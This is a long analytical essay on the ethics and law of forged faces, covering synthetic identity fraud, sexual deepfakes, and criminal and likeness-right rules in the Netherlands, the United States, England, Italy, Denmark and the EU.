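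Suppose a woman with a ruined credit record passes a bank's identity check with an invented face and name, borrows money and repays every instalment. Under the Federal Reserve's definition, this is synthetic identity fraud, even though nobody has lost anything. She tricked the bank into lending to a person who doesn't exist. Kirkpatrick's general idea that it matters who gets to decide fits this case well, but she overrode the bank's power to choose its borrowers, not anyone's authority over a face, so her forged portrait is wrong in the same way as a forged payslip.

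If she also uses a child's Social Security number, she wrongs the child. Story and Jenkins's account fits this case even though no likeness is involved, because lenders will now have a false idea of who the child is. Kirkpatrick's account fits it less well. He states the view broadly enough to cover "other identifying aspects" of a person's identity, but the specific right he defends concerns the use of a person's face and voice to generate performances.

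A picture of a stranger's face used to be good evidence that the person existed, but invented faces have made it poor evidence. This change would count as lost information on Fallis's measure. Rini's argument applies less directly because it concerns recordings that settle disputes about public events, which profile pictures never did. Any one forger contributes almost nothing to the loss, so it can't be the main reason a particular fraud is wrong. It is a better reason to object to services that supply invented faces to criminals in bulk.

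Forging a face may also wrong the people whose photographs were used to train the generator, many of whom presumably never agreed to it. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, discuss the closest case in the philosophical literature, pornography that combines parts of different real women into a figure who is none of them. They consider this a form of objectification because the resulting character is pliable and cannot consent to anything.

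Kirkpatrick's view gives conflicting answers about invented faces. He objects to using people's features as raw material, which a face generator does on a huge scale. But he bases that objection on people's interest in being the only author of their own acts, and an invented face doesn't make any real person appear to do anything. If using features as raw material were enough to wrong someone, a generated portrait in a furniture catalogue would wrong everyone in the training data as seriously as a bank fraudster's portrait does. Few people are likely to accept that. Someone may still have a fair complaint that a company took their photograph without asking, but that complaint is against the company and is the same whatever the generated face is used for.

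| What makes forging a face wrong | B's private deepfake of A | Invented face shown to a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Not wrong, unless B's changed attitude harms A | Wrong if it causes a loss or a risk of one |
| Damage to knowledge | Not wrong | Wrong, mostly because it deceives the bank |
| The subject would object | Arguably wrong | No subject, but deception and bad intent still count |
| Tampering with social identity | Not obviously wrong | Wrong only if a real person's details go with the face |
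| Oppression of women | Wrong as part of a practice | No explanation |
| Authority over one's face | Wrong | No explanation, unless use as training data is enough |

The account based on the oppression of women applies even to sexual images of invented women, because it concerns women as a group and doesn't depend on there being a particular victim.

### Uses that many people accept

The same software can make an actor look younger, and few people object if the actor agreed. Kirkpatrick also mentions synthetic speech for people who have lost their voices to illnesses such as ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. In his view, consent makes these uses acceptable, and a person can consent even to a deepfake that will harm them.

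The consent has to cover the particular use. An actor who agreed to appear in one film hasn't agreed to appear in a generated sequel, and someone who gave a partner an intimate picture hasn't agreed to its publication. Dead actors are a harder case. Kirkpatrick accepts their return to the screen when the film-makers have "the relevant permissions", but doesn't say who can give permission for a person who can no longer decide. (Whether the law lets heirs do so is a question about likeness rights.)

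The subject's consent doesn't settle what the maker owes to viewers. Cinema audiences know that actors pretend, so making an actor look younger misleads nobody about anything that matters to them. But a celebrity might agree to let a company generate a video in which they praise an investment they have never looked at. People who invested because of the video would have a complaint even though the celebrity agreed to it. The Blog of the APA's *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (2025) argues that using deepfakes honestly is harder than most people think. One reason is that a realistic video looks like a record of a real event unless viewers know otherwise.

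Satirical deepfakes can easily lose the context that marks them as fake. In May 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a deepfake in which Donald Trump urged Belgium to leave its climate agreements. According to Rini, the party said it meant to start a discussion, not to fool anyone, but some online commenters seem to have believed the video. The Italian programme's deepfake of Matteo Renzi also misled people once the clip spread without the rest of the programme. Satirists can avoid this by putting the disclosure inside the picture, where people who copy the clip are likely to copy it too, or by making the joke too absurd to believe.

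People disagree more about whether satirists also need permission. If they do, as Kirkpatrick's view implies for realistic deepfakes, politicians can veto jokes about themselves. De Ruiter's questions give a more moderate answer. The politician's objection to the portrayal counts against a satirical video, but the other considerations favour it if it deceives nobody and makes a fair political point. That seems the better result for public figures. Private people have much less reason to tolerate realistic videos of themselves, and almost anyone would refuse to be shown in a sexual video, even one labelled "satire".

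A documentary maker may also use a forged face to protect a witness who would be in danger if recognised. Blurring also hides the witness's expressions, but a swapped face can keep them. The witness agrees and benefits. If the new face belongs to a real person, that person has to agree as well, preferably knowing what the witness will say, because viewers and the people threatening the witness may connect that person with the testimony. An invented face avoids that danger unless it happens to resemble a real person.

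When a film-maker replaces a witness's face, nobody can recognise the witness and contradict them, so viewers have to rely on the film-maker's word that the witness exists and said these things. The film-maker therefore has to tell viewers that the face isn't the speaker's, and should keep the original footage so that an editor or a court can check it in confidence.

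## When is forging a face a crime?

In most countries, whether forging a face is a crime depends on what the forger does with the result. A film-maker disguising a witness may use the same software as a fraudster blending his own face with a stranger's. The man who opened accounts at ABN AMRO went to prison for offences that are not specific to AI. Most new deepfake offences cover sexual images, but a few cover deception in general.

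### One forged selfie in three legal systems

Suppose a man blends a photo of his face with the one on a stranger's passport, sends the result to a bank as his selfie, and opens an account in the stranger's name.

In the Netherlands, a person commits fraud if they use a false name or a trick to get a bank to hand over property or provide a service. The maximum sentence is four years. Forging a document that serves as proof carries up to six. Article 231a of the Dutch Criminal Code fits forged faces most closely. According to the bill's text on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, it covers anyone who forges biometric features or data for use in establishing a person's identity, if they aim to hide their own identity or to hide or misuse someone else's. The maximum sentence is also six years.

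The drafters of Article 231a were thinking of physical changes to the body. Prosecutors who commented on an early version, in advice on Officiële bekendmakingen, understood the target to be people who mutilate their fingertips or have surgery on their fingers or face to get a new identity. But a government letter on the same site counts photographs of the face among the biometric identifiers. *Identity fraud penalty in the Netherlands*, a guide by the law firm Law & More, also puts facial images under the article. A blended selfie therefore fits the wording well.

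According to the same letter to parliament, a separate offence of identity fraud would add nothing legally. Parliament created one anyway, through the *Amendement van het lid Dijkhoff c.s.* (Dijkhoff, 2013). The resulting Article 231b punishes the use of another person's identifying details, other than biometric ones, with up to five years in prison where this could cause harm.

DutchNews.nl lists the ABN AMRO charges as fraud, forging documents and using stolen personal details. The last charge sounds like Article 231b, and it isn't clear whether prosecutors also used 231a. A Dutch court that sentences someone for several offences may go a third above the highest single maximum, so the man probably faced up to eight years in prison, and he was sentenced to two and a half.

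In the United States, federal prosecutors would probably start with bank fraud, a scheme to get a bank's money or property by false statements, which carries up to 30 years in prison. If the man only wanted an account to receive other people's money, it would be simpler to charge him with making a false statement to influence the bank's decision, because that offence requires no loss.

Prosecutors could add a charge of aggravated identity theft, because the passport belongs to a real person. This offence is using another person's "means of identification" without authority during certain other felonies, and the judge must add two years to the sentence for the main crime. The legal definition of that term covers unique biometric data as well as names and numbers, so a faithful copy of the victim's face may count. It is less clear whether a blend of the victim's face and someone else's would.

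England has no offence called identity theft. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain money or property or to expose someone else to a loss. Someone who submits a forged selfie to a bank for this purpose has committed the offence even if the bank turns them down. The Act also covers representations made to a machine, so it applies even if only software processed the picture. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Someone who sells face-swapping software knowing that it is designed for fraud can be guilty of an offence before any customer uses it.

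Deepfake cases have reached court under these general offences. Henry Nimo and James Ashong each got 27 months for fraud and money laundering in a scheme linked to romance fraudsters overseas (McGachy, *Basingstoke man jailed after using deepfake technology to launder money*, 2026). In Florida, a man who posed as a popular online streamer, partly with an AI copy of the streamer's voice, took about $260,000 in cryptocurrency from investors and was sentenced to 47 months in federal prison (US Department of Justice, *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison*, 2026).

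### When nobody's identity was stolen

The identity-theft offences don't apply if the passport and the face both belong to a person who doesn't exist. Article 231b requires another person's data. For aggravated identity theft, the US Supreme Court held in Flores-Figueroa v. United States (2009) that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the identification belonged to a real person. A fraudster who makes up a Social Security number that turns out to be a child's may therefore avoid the extra two-year sentence, though misusing the number is a separate offence.

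Fraud law still applies when the identity is invented, because the bank is still deceived. A woman with a ruined credit record who borrows under an invented name and repays every instalment would probably be guilty in England, since a temporary gain counts and the prosecution doesn't have to prove a loss. She would have to argue that she wasn't dishonest, which is difficult with a made-up name and face. In the United States she would have made a false statement to a bank.

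Prosecutors can also charge the people who make the documents. The US Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* describes a website that sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences for use in online identity checks. Customers could choose a scan or a photograph of the document on a table, and could buy up to 1,000 at once. SC Media's *Man pleads guilty to operating AI fake ID website OnlyFake* adds that they could enter personal details or have them generated at random, so some of the documents presumably didn't name a real person.

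Yurii Nazarenko, the Ukrainian who ran the OnlyFake site, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. Prosecutors didn't need to find anyone whose identity he had stolen. He faced up to 15 years in prison, the same maximum as the ordinary forger of licences and passports in the US Department of Justice's *NJ man pleads guilty to document fraud*. Nazarenko had sold more than 10,000 documents and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that the judge considered the year Nazarenko had already spent in custody sufficient.

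Another Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, sold the stolen identities of real Americans to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. He agreed to forfeit a similar sum, more than $1.4 million, but was sentenced to 60 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. He had pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. The two mandatory years for identity theft explain part of the difference, and the North Korean connection may explain some of the rest.

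| Offence | Does it apply if the person is wholly invented? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch fraud | Yes | 4 years |
| Dutch forgery of biometric data (231a) | Probably, if the user is hiding their own identity | 6 years |
| Dutch use of another's data (231b) | No | 5 years |
| US bank fraud | Yes | 30 years |
| US identification-document fraud | Yes | Usually 15 years |
| US aggravated identity theft | No | 2 years, added to another sentence |
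| English fraud by false representation | Yes | 10 years |

Article 231a is the only offence in the table aimed at the forged face itself. It can be used against invented faces only if a court accepts that a face belonging to nobody can be a biometric feature. That seems likely, because the article covers people who hide their own identity without taking anyone else's.

### Offences for sexual images

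The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, is the first federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, whether they are genuine or forged. Several states already had such laws. For a forged image of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and that:

- it shows an identifiable person and a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a genuine picture;
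- that person didn't consent to its publication;
- the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the picture isn't a matter of public concern;
- the defendant meant to harm the person, or the publication did harm them.

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. The test of intent is also different for minors. Threatening to publish is a crime too. Hoodline (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service counts seven offences in the Act.

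The Act doesn't cover the private deepfake in Öhman's case, because B never publishes or threatens to publish it. Kirkpatrick's other forger, who copies a pornographic actor's scene frame by frame, might also escape liability, because the actor had already sold a performance of exactly what the copy shows. Nor does the Act cover a crude forgery, which fails the first test however much it distresses the victim.

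Prosecutors believe James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act. According to the US Department of Justice, he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 AI models on his phone, and harassed his victims with calls, messages and forged sexual images. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 15 years. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he had made more than 700 images and posted them to a site dedicated to child sexual abuse. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. These charges presumably account for most of the sentence, since the Act's maximum sentences are low.

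The case was also unusually easy to solve, because Strahler had phoned his victims and admitted to local police that he had sent the material. Experts told Michigan Public that such prosecutions are getting harder (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026). Authorities can sometimes act against a website without first catching its users. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains of sites that published forged nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot (*Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

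English law goes further. Since January 2024 it has been a crime to share an intimate picture that shows, or appears to show, someone who hasn't consented. Sharing it to humiliate the person, or for sexual gratification, carries up to two years in prison. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create a forged intimate picture of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to. In Öhman's case, B would therefore commit an offence in England, even though nobody would ever find out.

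The EU has banned some of the tools used to make fake nudes. In June 2026 the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package that includes a ban on "nudifier" apps. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems that generate nude images of real people or remove clothes from photographs, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The package also postponed some other AI Act deadlines, so the abstentions don't measure opposition to the ban. Member governments gave final approval on 29 June. The ban applies from December 2026, so there is no record of enforcement yet.

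Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the ban faces an administrative fine, not a criminal penalty. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent if doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

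Cases are again harder when the person depicted is invented. In August 2026 a US federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material, Cole reports.

### The 48-hour removal duty

The Take It Down Act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty extends to duplicates, and each violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the requirement on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026).

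The FTC has since sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudifying tools, objecting that the companies seem to give victims no way to request removal. A company could meet that objection by adding a request form and keep selling the tool, which the EU ban wouldn't allow.

Cole reports that free-speech advocates, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, fear the 48-hour limit will lead to misuse and censorship. A platform has a strong financial reason to remove anything that somebody complains about. Suppose it thinks a request has a 1% chance of being justified, and that the FTC would pursue 1% of failures. Leaving the picture up then has an expected cost of

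0.01 × 0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $5.31

That is probably more than a single post earns. Platforms risk little by removing a lawful picture, because the Act protects them if they do so in good faith. The removal duty also lacks the criminal offence's exception for matters of public concern, so a politician could use it to seek the removal of a genuine picture that a newspaper had good reason to publish.

Defenders of the duty can reply that delay hurts a victim more than an uploader. People copy a sexual image within hours, and nobody can recall the copies, whereas the owner of a lawful picture can usually post it again. Requests must also carry a signature and a statement made in good faith. These are good reasons for a short deadline, but they don't explain why the Act gives the uploader no right of appeal and has no specific penalty for knowingly false requests. Congress could add both without slowing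 removals.

The FTC's complaint site is unlikely to settle the dispute because it collects complaints about images that platforms left up, not about lawful images they took down.

### Why sexual images came first

Fraud law already covered using a forged face to steal money, but publishing a sexual deepfake often broke no criminal law. Nobody lost money, and if the forger openly called the picture fake, there was no deception to prosecute. Laws against sharing private sexual pictures were generally written for genuine photographs and films. England's 2015 offence expressly excluded pictures that were sexual only because somebody had altered them, which left out almost every sexual deepfake.

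A sexual offence is also easier to draft than a general ban on deceptive faces, which would need exceptions for satire, film and the protection of witnesses. Legislators can make consent the test, because very few people have a good reason to publish a realistic sexual image of someone who objects. Sexual offences were probably easier to pass too, since legislators can more easily picture a woman whose classmates are sharing a forged nude of her than a lender with a bad loan.

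### Offences against deception in general

Italy has gone furthest beyond sexual images. Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, punishes anyone who unjustly harms a person by spreading images, videos or voices of them that were forged or altered with AI, without their consent, if the material could mislead people about whether it is genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors usually need a complaint from the person harmed. The offence would cover the fake newscasts of Mark Carney, with Carney as the victim, but the investors who lost their savings to them would have to rely on fraud law. The offence doesn't cover invented faces.

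Several US states have their own criminal laws. A 2025 Pennsylvania law makes it a crime, called digital forgery, to create and distribute a realistic fake of an identifiable person's face or voice with intent to defraud or injure. The offense is a felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison, when it is part of a scheme to defraud or steal. In New Jersey, making or sharing deceptive AI media to commit another crime is punishable by up to five years in prison. *Is This Real?* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a growing number of state laws that impose civil or criminal liability for AI copies of a person's likeness or voice.

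Malta has announced changes but was still preparing them in the summer of 2026. The Malta Independent's *Criminalising the malicious use of deep fakes* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the government promised in January to address AI used for harassment, blackmail or bullying, a list that does not include fraud.

### Does fraud with a forged face need its own crime?

The case against new deepfake laws is that fraud is already illegal, whatever tool the fraudster uses. Hugenholtz (2026) reports that a 2021 Tilburg University study for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre found existing Dutch law generally sufficient for deepfakes. Lim (2024), in *Demystifying Generative AI, Synthetic Content and Fraud*, quotes Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which similarly argued that consumer, privacy and negligence law had coped with many of the same harms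 from earlier technologies. Lim adds that Australia's ban on misleading conduct would probably cover cryptocurrency adverts that use deepfaked celebrities.

If a law defined the crime by the use of AI, prosecutors would also have to prove that a selfie came from a face-swapping program and not from a skilled retoucher, although either kind of image would deceive the bank equally.

Those who want a separate offence can point out that fraud law treats the bank or the investor as the victim and mostly ignores the person whose face the criminal used. Fraud also normally requires an intended gain or loss of money or property, so it doesn't cover a forged video meant only to ruin someone's reputation. A separate offence would also require police to record these cases separately, which the FBI's AI label doesn't do.

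The argument for heavier sentences is weaker. Italy's 2025 law lets courts increase the sentence for any crime in which AI made the method more insidious or the consequences worse. Suppose one forger in 100 is caught and imprisoned for 30 months. That averages about nine days per forger. Adding a year to every sentence raises the average to about 13 days, while catching two forgers in 100 raises it to 18. Criminologists have also generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

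Offenders are hard to catch because so many work from another country. Romania had to extradite Nazarenko before a New York court could deal with him. Police could arrest the two men jailed in England because they were in the country, unlike the overseas fraudsters they were linked to. Convictions are therefore better evidence of which offenders police can reach than of who runs these schemes.

An offence like Article 231a still seems worth having because it applies whatever tool the forger used, whether or not the face belongs to a real person, and before the bank has lost money. An extra penalty for using AI would add little. Drimble's *Hogere straffen voor bankoplichters, maar deze pinner is nog spoorloos* (2026) reports that people who pose as bank staff in the Netherlands now receive heavier sentences, yet a 79-year-old man from Oldenzaal still lost €4,350 after a fake text message.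 Police haven't found the man who withdrew the money in Amersfoort.

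## Should people have a legal right over their own face?

When police can't reach a forger, the person whose face the forger used may still want the picture removed or compensation. A likeness right, a legal right to control the use of one's face, voice or appearance, would let them ask for both without a prosecutor. Kirkpatrick's moral argument that people have authority over their own faces supports such a right. Most countries already provide parts of it through older laws on advertising, reputation, privacy and personal data. Legislators in Denmark and the United States are now considering a single right for everybody.

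### What a depicted person can already claim

In the United States, the right of publicity bars businesses from using someone's name, likeness or voice commercially without permission, according to *Is This Real?*. Canadian courts recognise a similar claim, which SmarterArticles' *Your Face Is Not Yours* (2026) traces to a 1971 Ontario case. Chrysler had used a photograph of the football player Bobby Krouse in its promotional material, and the trial judge ruled for him. Krouse lost on appeal in 1973 because the judges thought Chrysler had traded on football's popularity rather than his. But they accepted that people could sue when someone exploited their personality for profit.

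Claims like this favour the famous. A court can measure a celebrity's loss by the fee they would have charged for the endorsement. Mark Carney's apparent endorsement of an investment platform has this kind of value. A schoolteacher's face has almost no advertising value, and even a successful claim might bring in less than the lawyer costs. English law is narrower still because it has no general image right. Rihanna won a case against Topshop over a T-shirt with her picture on it only because the judges accepted that buyers were likely to think she had approved it.

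Defamation law protects ordinary people too, but only if the forgery makes others think worse of them, so it doesn't help someone whose face appears in a harmless fake. In American courts, public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the material was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Privacy law mainly protects private facts and situations, but a forger can work from pictures the person posted publicly.

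EU data-protection law comes closest to treating everyone alike. A recognisable picture of a face is personal data, so anyone who publishes a forgery of a real person needs that person's consent or another legal basis. The victim can demand deletion, complain to a regulator free of charge and claim compensation. Faces get the stricter protection for biometric data only when software processes them to identify someone, as a bank's face matching does. A face-swapping program extracts much the same measurements to copy the person, so the stricter rules may not apply. The law also exempts purely private activity and allows exceptions for journalism and satire.

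None of these laws gives a claim to the people a forgery deceives. The woman in Sault Ste. Marie who lost her savings can't sue over Carney's likeness. She can sue for fraud, but the people who took her money are probably overseas and impossible to find.

### Denmark's bill

Denmark's three governing parties and six others agreed in June 2025 to protect everyone against realistic digital imitations. The start date has slipped several times. The law firm Lindahl's summary, *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, gave it as 31 March 2026, and the ministry's draft as 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

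Section 73a of the Danish culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* forbids making available to the public, without a person's consent, a realistic digital imitation of their physical characteristics, such as their face, voice or movements. "Realistic" means that people could mistake the imitation for the real person. A video that gave someone neon green skin and pink eyes would probably fall outside the rule, but one that added discreet elf ears might not. A clear statement that the picture is computer-generated would also usually take it outside the rule. The October bill has the same main features, though details may have changed.

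The rule applies equally to pictures made with AI and with ordinary editing software, but not to pictures that stay private. In Öhman's case of the pornographic deepfake that nobody else ever sees, B would not have broken any Danish rule on sharing imitations, although a separate criminal offence covers the unjustified production of sexual material.

Consent has to be voluntary, specific and informed, and the publisher has to prove it. The person can withdraw consent at any time, but only for future publication, and withdrawing it doesn't automatically end a contract. The protection extends to foreigners, so Carney would be protected in Denmark.

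Section 73a doesn't apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, or criticism of power or society. This exception doesn't cover misinformation that poses a specific and serious danger to other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's examples are a realistic fake of a police chief encouraging vigilante justice and one of a public figure urging people to make particular large financial transactions. News organisations may show an imitation where they need it to report current events, but not merely as an illustration.

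Breaking section 73a wouldn't be a crime, but a court could order a platform or publisher to remove the imitation, and the person depicted could claim compensation under ordinary civil law. Performers would have stronger rights under section 65a, a separate clause on imitations of their performances, which entitles them to a reasonable fee for the use as well as compensation for any further damage. A singer could therefore claim a fee for a faked performance without showing a loss, but a teacher who was imitated could not.

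### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, an American bill, would create a federal intellectual property right that lets every individual control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. People and companies would be liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas, according to Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. The record industry's trade body is among the backers quoted in IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026).

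The bill then went to the full Senate. María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean introduced a House version (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026), but no House committee had taken it up by the time of the Senate vote.

The version senators introduced in April 2025 shows most fully how the right would work, although the 2026 bill may differ in detail. It covered highly realistic computer-generated depictions of an identifiable person doing something they hadn't done, and real performances that somebody had materially altered. Publishers would have been liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Companies would also have been liable for supplying tools designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people.

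That version exempted news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica was sexually explicit. A documentary lost its exemption if it gave the false impression that the person had taken part. After a valid notice, platforms had to take the replica down and keep matching copies from returning. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy, reports that the 2026 bill sets a maximum penalty for platforms of $750,000 per work but describes the figure as unconfirmed.

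Tennessee already has a similar law, the ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. It protects everyone's voice as well as their image, and lets people sue the suppliers of tools whose main purpose is making unauthorised copies.

| Clause | Danish draft of 2025 | NO FAKES Act, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear label saying the picture is AI-made | Usually makes it lawful | No defence |
| Length of a licence | No fixed limit | At most 10 years for adults, in writing, with the uses described |
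| Protection after death | 50 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 if the likeness is still in use |
| Minimum payment | None | $5,000 per work |

The difference over labels reflects two ideas of what is wrong with a forged face. The Danish drafters mainly want to stop people from mistaking the fake for the person, while the American senators protect people's control over their likeness even when nobody is fooled, which is close to Kirkpatrick's view.

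### What the right would add

Someone made a deepfake of Stampe, the Danish minister, by turning a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. Under existing Danish criminal law, she would have to show that the manipulation was improper, and she would normally have to bring the case herself. Defamation would require an attack on her honour. The new clause requires neither impropriety nor an attack on honour, and Axelsson notes in *Owning the Self* that people could claim compensation without proving damage to their reputation. The victim would also not have to prove that the publisher acted deliberately.

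Removal requests would also become simpler. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content, a user who reports a post has to explain why it is illegal (Karttunen, 2026, *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*). A moderator can rarely judge whether a video is defamatory or whether a publisher had a legal basis for using someone's data. It is much easier to judge a report that a realistic video shows the user's face and that the user didn't agree to it. Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, points out that regulators can already fine platforms that ignore such reports.

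The right would also cover ordinary people, whereas Danish cases over images have mostly concerned public figures, according to Mathiasen, Stilhoff and Bay (2025) in *Deepfakes*. The ministry's examples involved the actor Buster Larsen in 1965 and the television presenter Andrea Elisabeth Rudolph in 2010.

Critics reply that Denmark already has laws against identity theft, sexual forgeries, defamation and unauthorised advertising, and that governments should enforce those instead. They are partly right, since these laws miss only a fairly small group of realistic fakes, those that are neither sexual nor commercial and don't clearly damage anyone's reputation. But victims of fakes that the laws already cover would also benefit from one simple ground for removal, which would probably help them more than a new right to sue.

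Putting the right in copyright law is harder to defend. Copyright protects creative works, and people don't create their faces. The legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz objects that copyright exists to encourage licensing and sharing, the opposite of the bill's purpose, according to a parliamentary question to Denmark's culture minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025). Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, call the Danish proposal fundamentally flawed for related reasons.

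According to the legal news service MLex, the European Commission has also doubted that intellectual property law is the right tool, and warned that the bill could go beyond EU copyright rules and add to platforms' obligations. The Danish ministry accepts that the right isn't really copyright and proposes renaming the law the "Copyright etc. Act". The label matters less than the content, but treating the right as copyright could bring in copyright practices such as licensing and automatic removal.

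### Objections about speech, contracts and cost

Satirists have reason to worry about the Danish bill. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* contains a question to the minister about a warning from the think tank Justitia that Danish law doesn't clearly define "misinformation". Under the draft, a satirist could lose the exception for satire because some viewers were misled, even if the satirist didn't know that they could be.

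The ministry says that the danger must be specific and serious, and that politicians have to tolerate more criticism than private people. Clear satire would stay lawful. Stampe told B.T. that the courts would decide difficult cases, but admitted that the line would be hard to draw. In her own example, the video's makers might have added the word "satire" at the end or posted it on a satirical page. But the draft suggests that both picture and sound should make the joke clear. Many people watch with the sound off or only listen, so a label in the last few seconds might not be enough.

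American critics raise the same problem under the First Amendment. Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt voiced such concerns before the unanimous vote, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The 2025 version's exceptions for news and parody partly addressed them, but proving in court that a film is a parody is still expensive. Removing liability for clearly labelled fakes, as Denmark would, protects more speech. It would leave people who object to realistic fakes that deceive nobody without a claim, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff for non-sexual pictures.

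People might also sign the right away. The campaign groups Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation worry that companies could obtain licences through terms that users accept with a click. A young actor who needs the job may also have little choice about a clause in a contract. The ten-year limit helps, since someone who signs at 20 regains control by 30, but a licence can still cover most of a short career. Requiring a description of the intended uses protects people better, as long as courts reject descriptions such as "any media". Denmark's requirement for specific and revocable consent appears stronger, but the draft also lets people agree to transfer the right to later use of an imitation.

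A right that people must enforce themselves may also favour those who can afford lawyers. Suppose a Danish victim would win €3,000 and a lawyer charges €10,000. The victim would lose €7,000 even after winning, unless the court makes the defendant pay the legal costs. The American minimum of $5,000 wouldn't cover that fee for one video, but it would for several. Reporting a video to a platform is free, so legal fees matter much more for compensation than for removal.

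Making removal easy could lead platforms to take down posts over doubtful complaints. Senator Alex Padilla brought up the duties that NO FAKES would put on platforms. In the earlier example of a doubtful complaint under the Take It Down Act, leaving a picture up had an expected cost of about $5. With a $750,000 penalty, the expected cost would be $75, more than almost any single post is worth to a platform. European uploaders have better protection because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for a removal and requires all but small ones to offer a free way to challenge it. Congress could copy both rules.

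### Why the right does little against fraud

Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's lead sponsors, said that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit people's likenesses (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). But a right of this kind doesn't cover many of the frauds that use forged faces. The Danish clause probably wouldn't apply to the man who sent blended selfies to ABN AMRO or the people who showed a fake finance chief to one Arup employee, because they didn't make the forgeries available to the public.

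No one holds the right to an invented face. The Danish clause protects only natural persons, and the 2025 American version required an identifiable individual. A bank that lends to an invented person can still sue for its loss.

The fake Carney newscasts are public and show a real person, so a likeness right fits them well. Yet fraudulent adverts are already illegal, and anyone in the EU can report them. The right would mainly make the platform's decision easier, because it could check whether Carney agreed to the video instead of whether the investment is genuine. That could speed up removal and protect people who haven't yet seen the advert. But Denmark's rules apply only in Denmark, so a platform could block the video there and leave it visible everywhere else.

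Suing the makers would rarely work. A claimant has to identify them, win in court and then persuade a court in another country to enforce the judgment against someone who has probably moved the money. If Carney succeeded, the compensation would go to him, not to the investors. A platform is easier to find, but a penalty under NO FAKES would also go to the person depicted.

In August 2026, after the reports about the Carney adverts, Ontario minister Stephen Crawford urged Canada's federal government to ban AI deepfakes and impersonations altogether. Such a ban could include invented faces and private calls, which a likeness right does not cover. But it would need exceptions for uses such as film, and the people behind the adverts already ignore the law against fraud, so they would have little reason to obey a ban.

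## What do labelling rules require, and do they stop fraud?

Unlike a likeness right, which lets people object to a forged face, labelling rules let anyone make one as long as they disclose it. The most detailed are in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation and fraud among the risks the article should reduce. But a selfie marked "AI" would have been useless to the man who sent blended selfies to ABN AMRO. The rules can help against people like him mainly through hidden marks that software adds whether or not the user wants them.

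### Who has to mark and who has to label

Article 50 gives separate duties to providers, who supply AI systems under their own name, and to deployers, who use them. A provider must make sure generated or altered images, audio, video and text carry a mark that software can read. A deployer who makes a deepfake must tell people that it was generated or altered by the time they first see or hear it. The deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need special software to find it.

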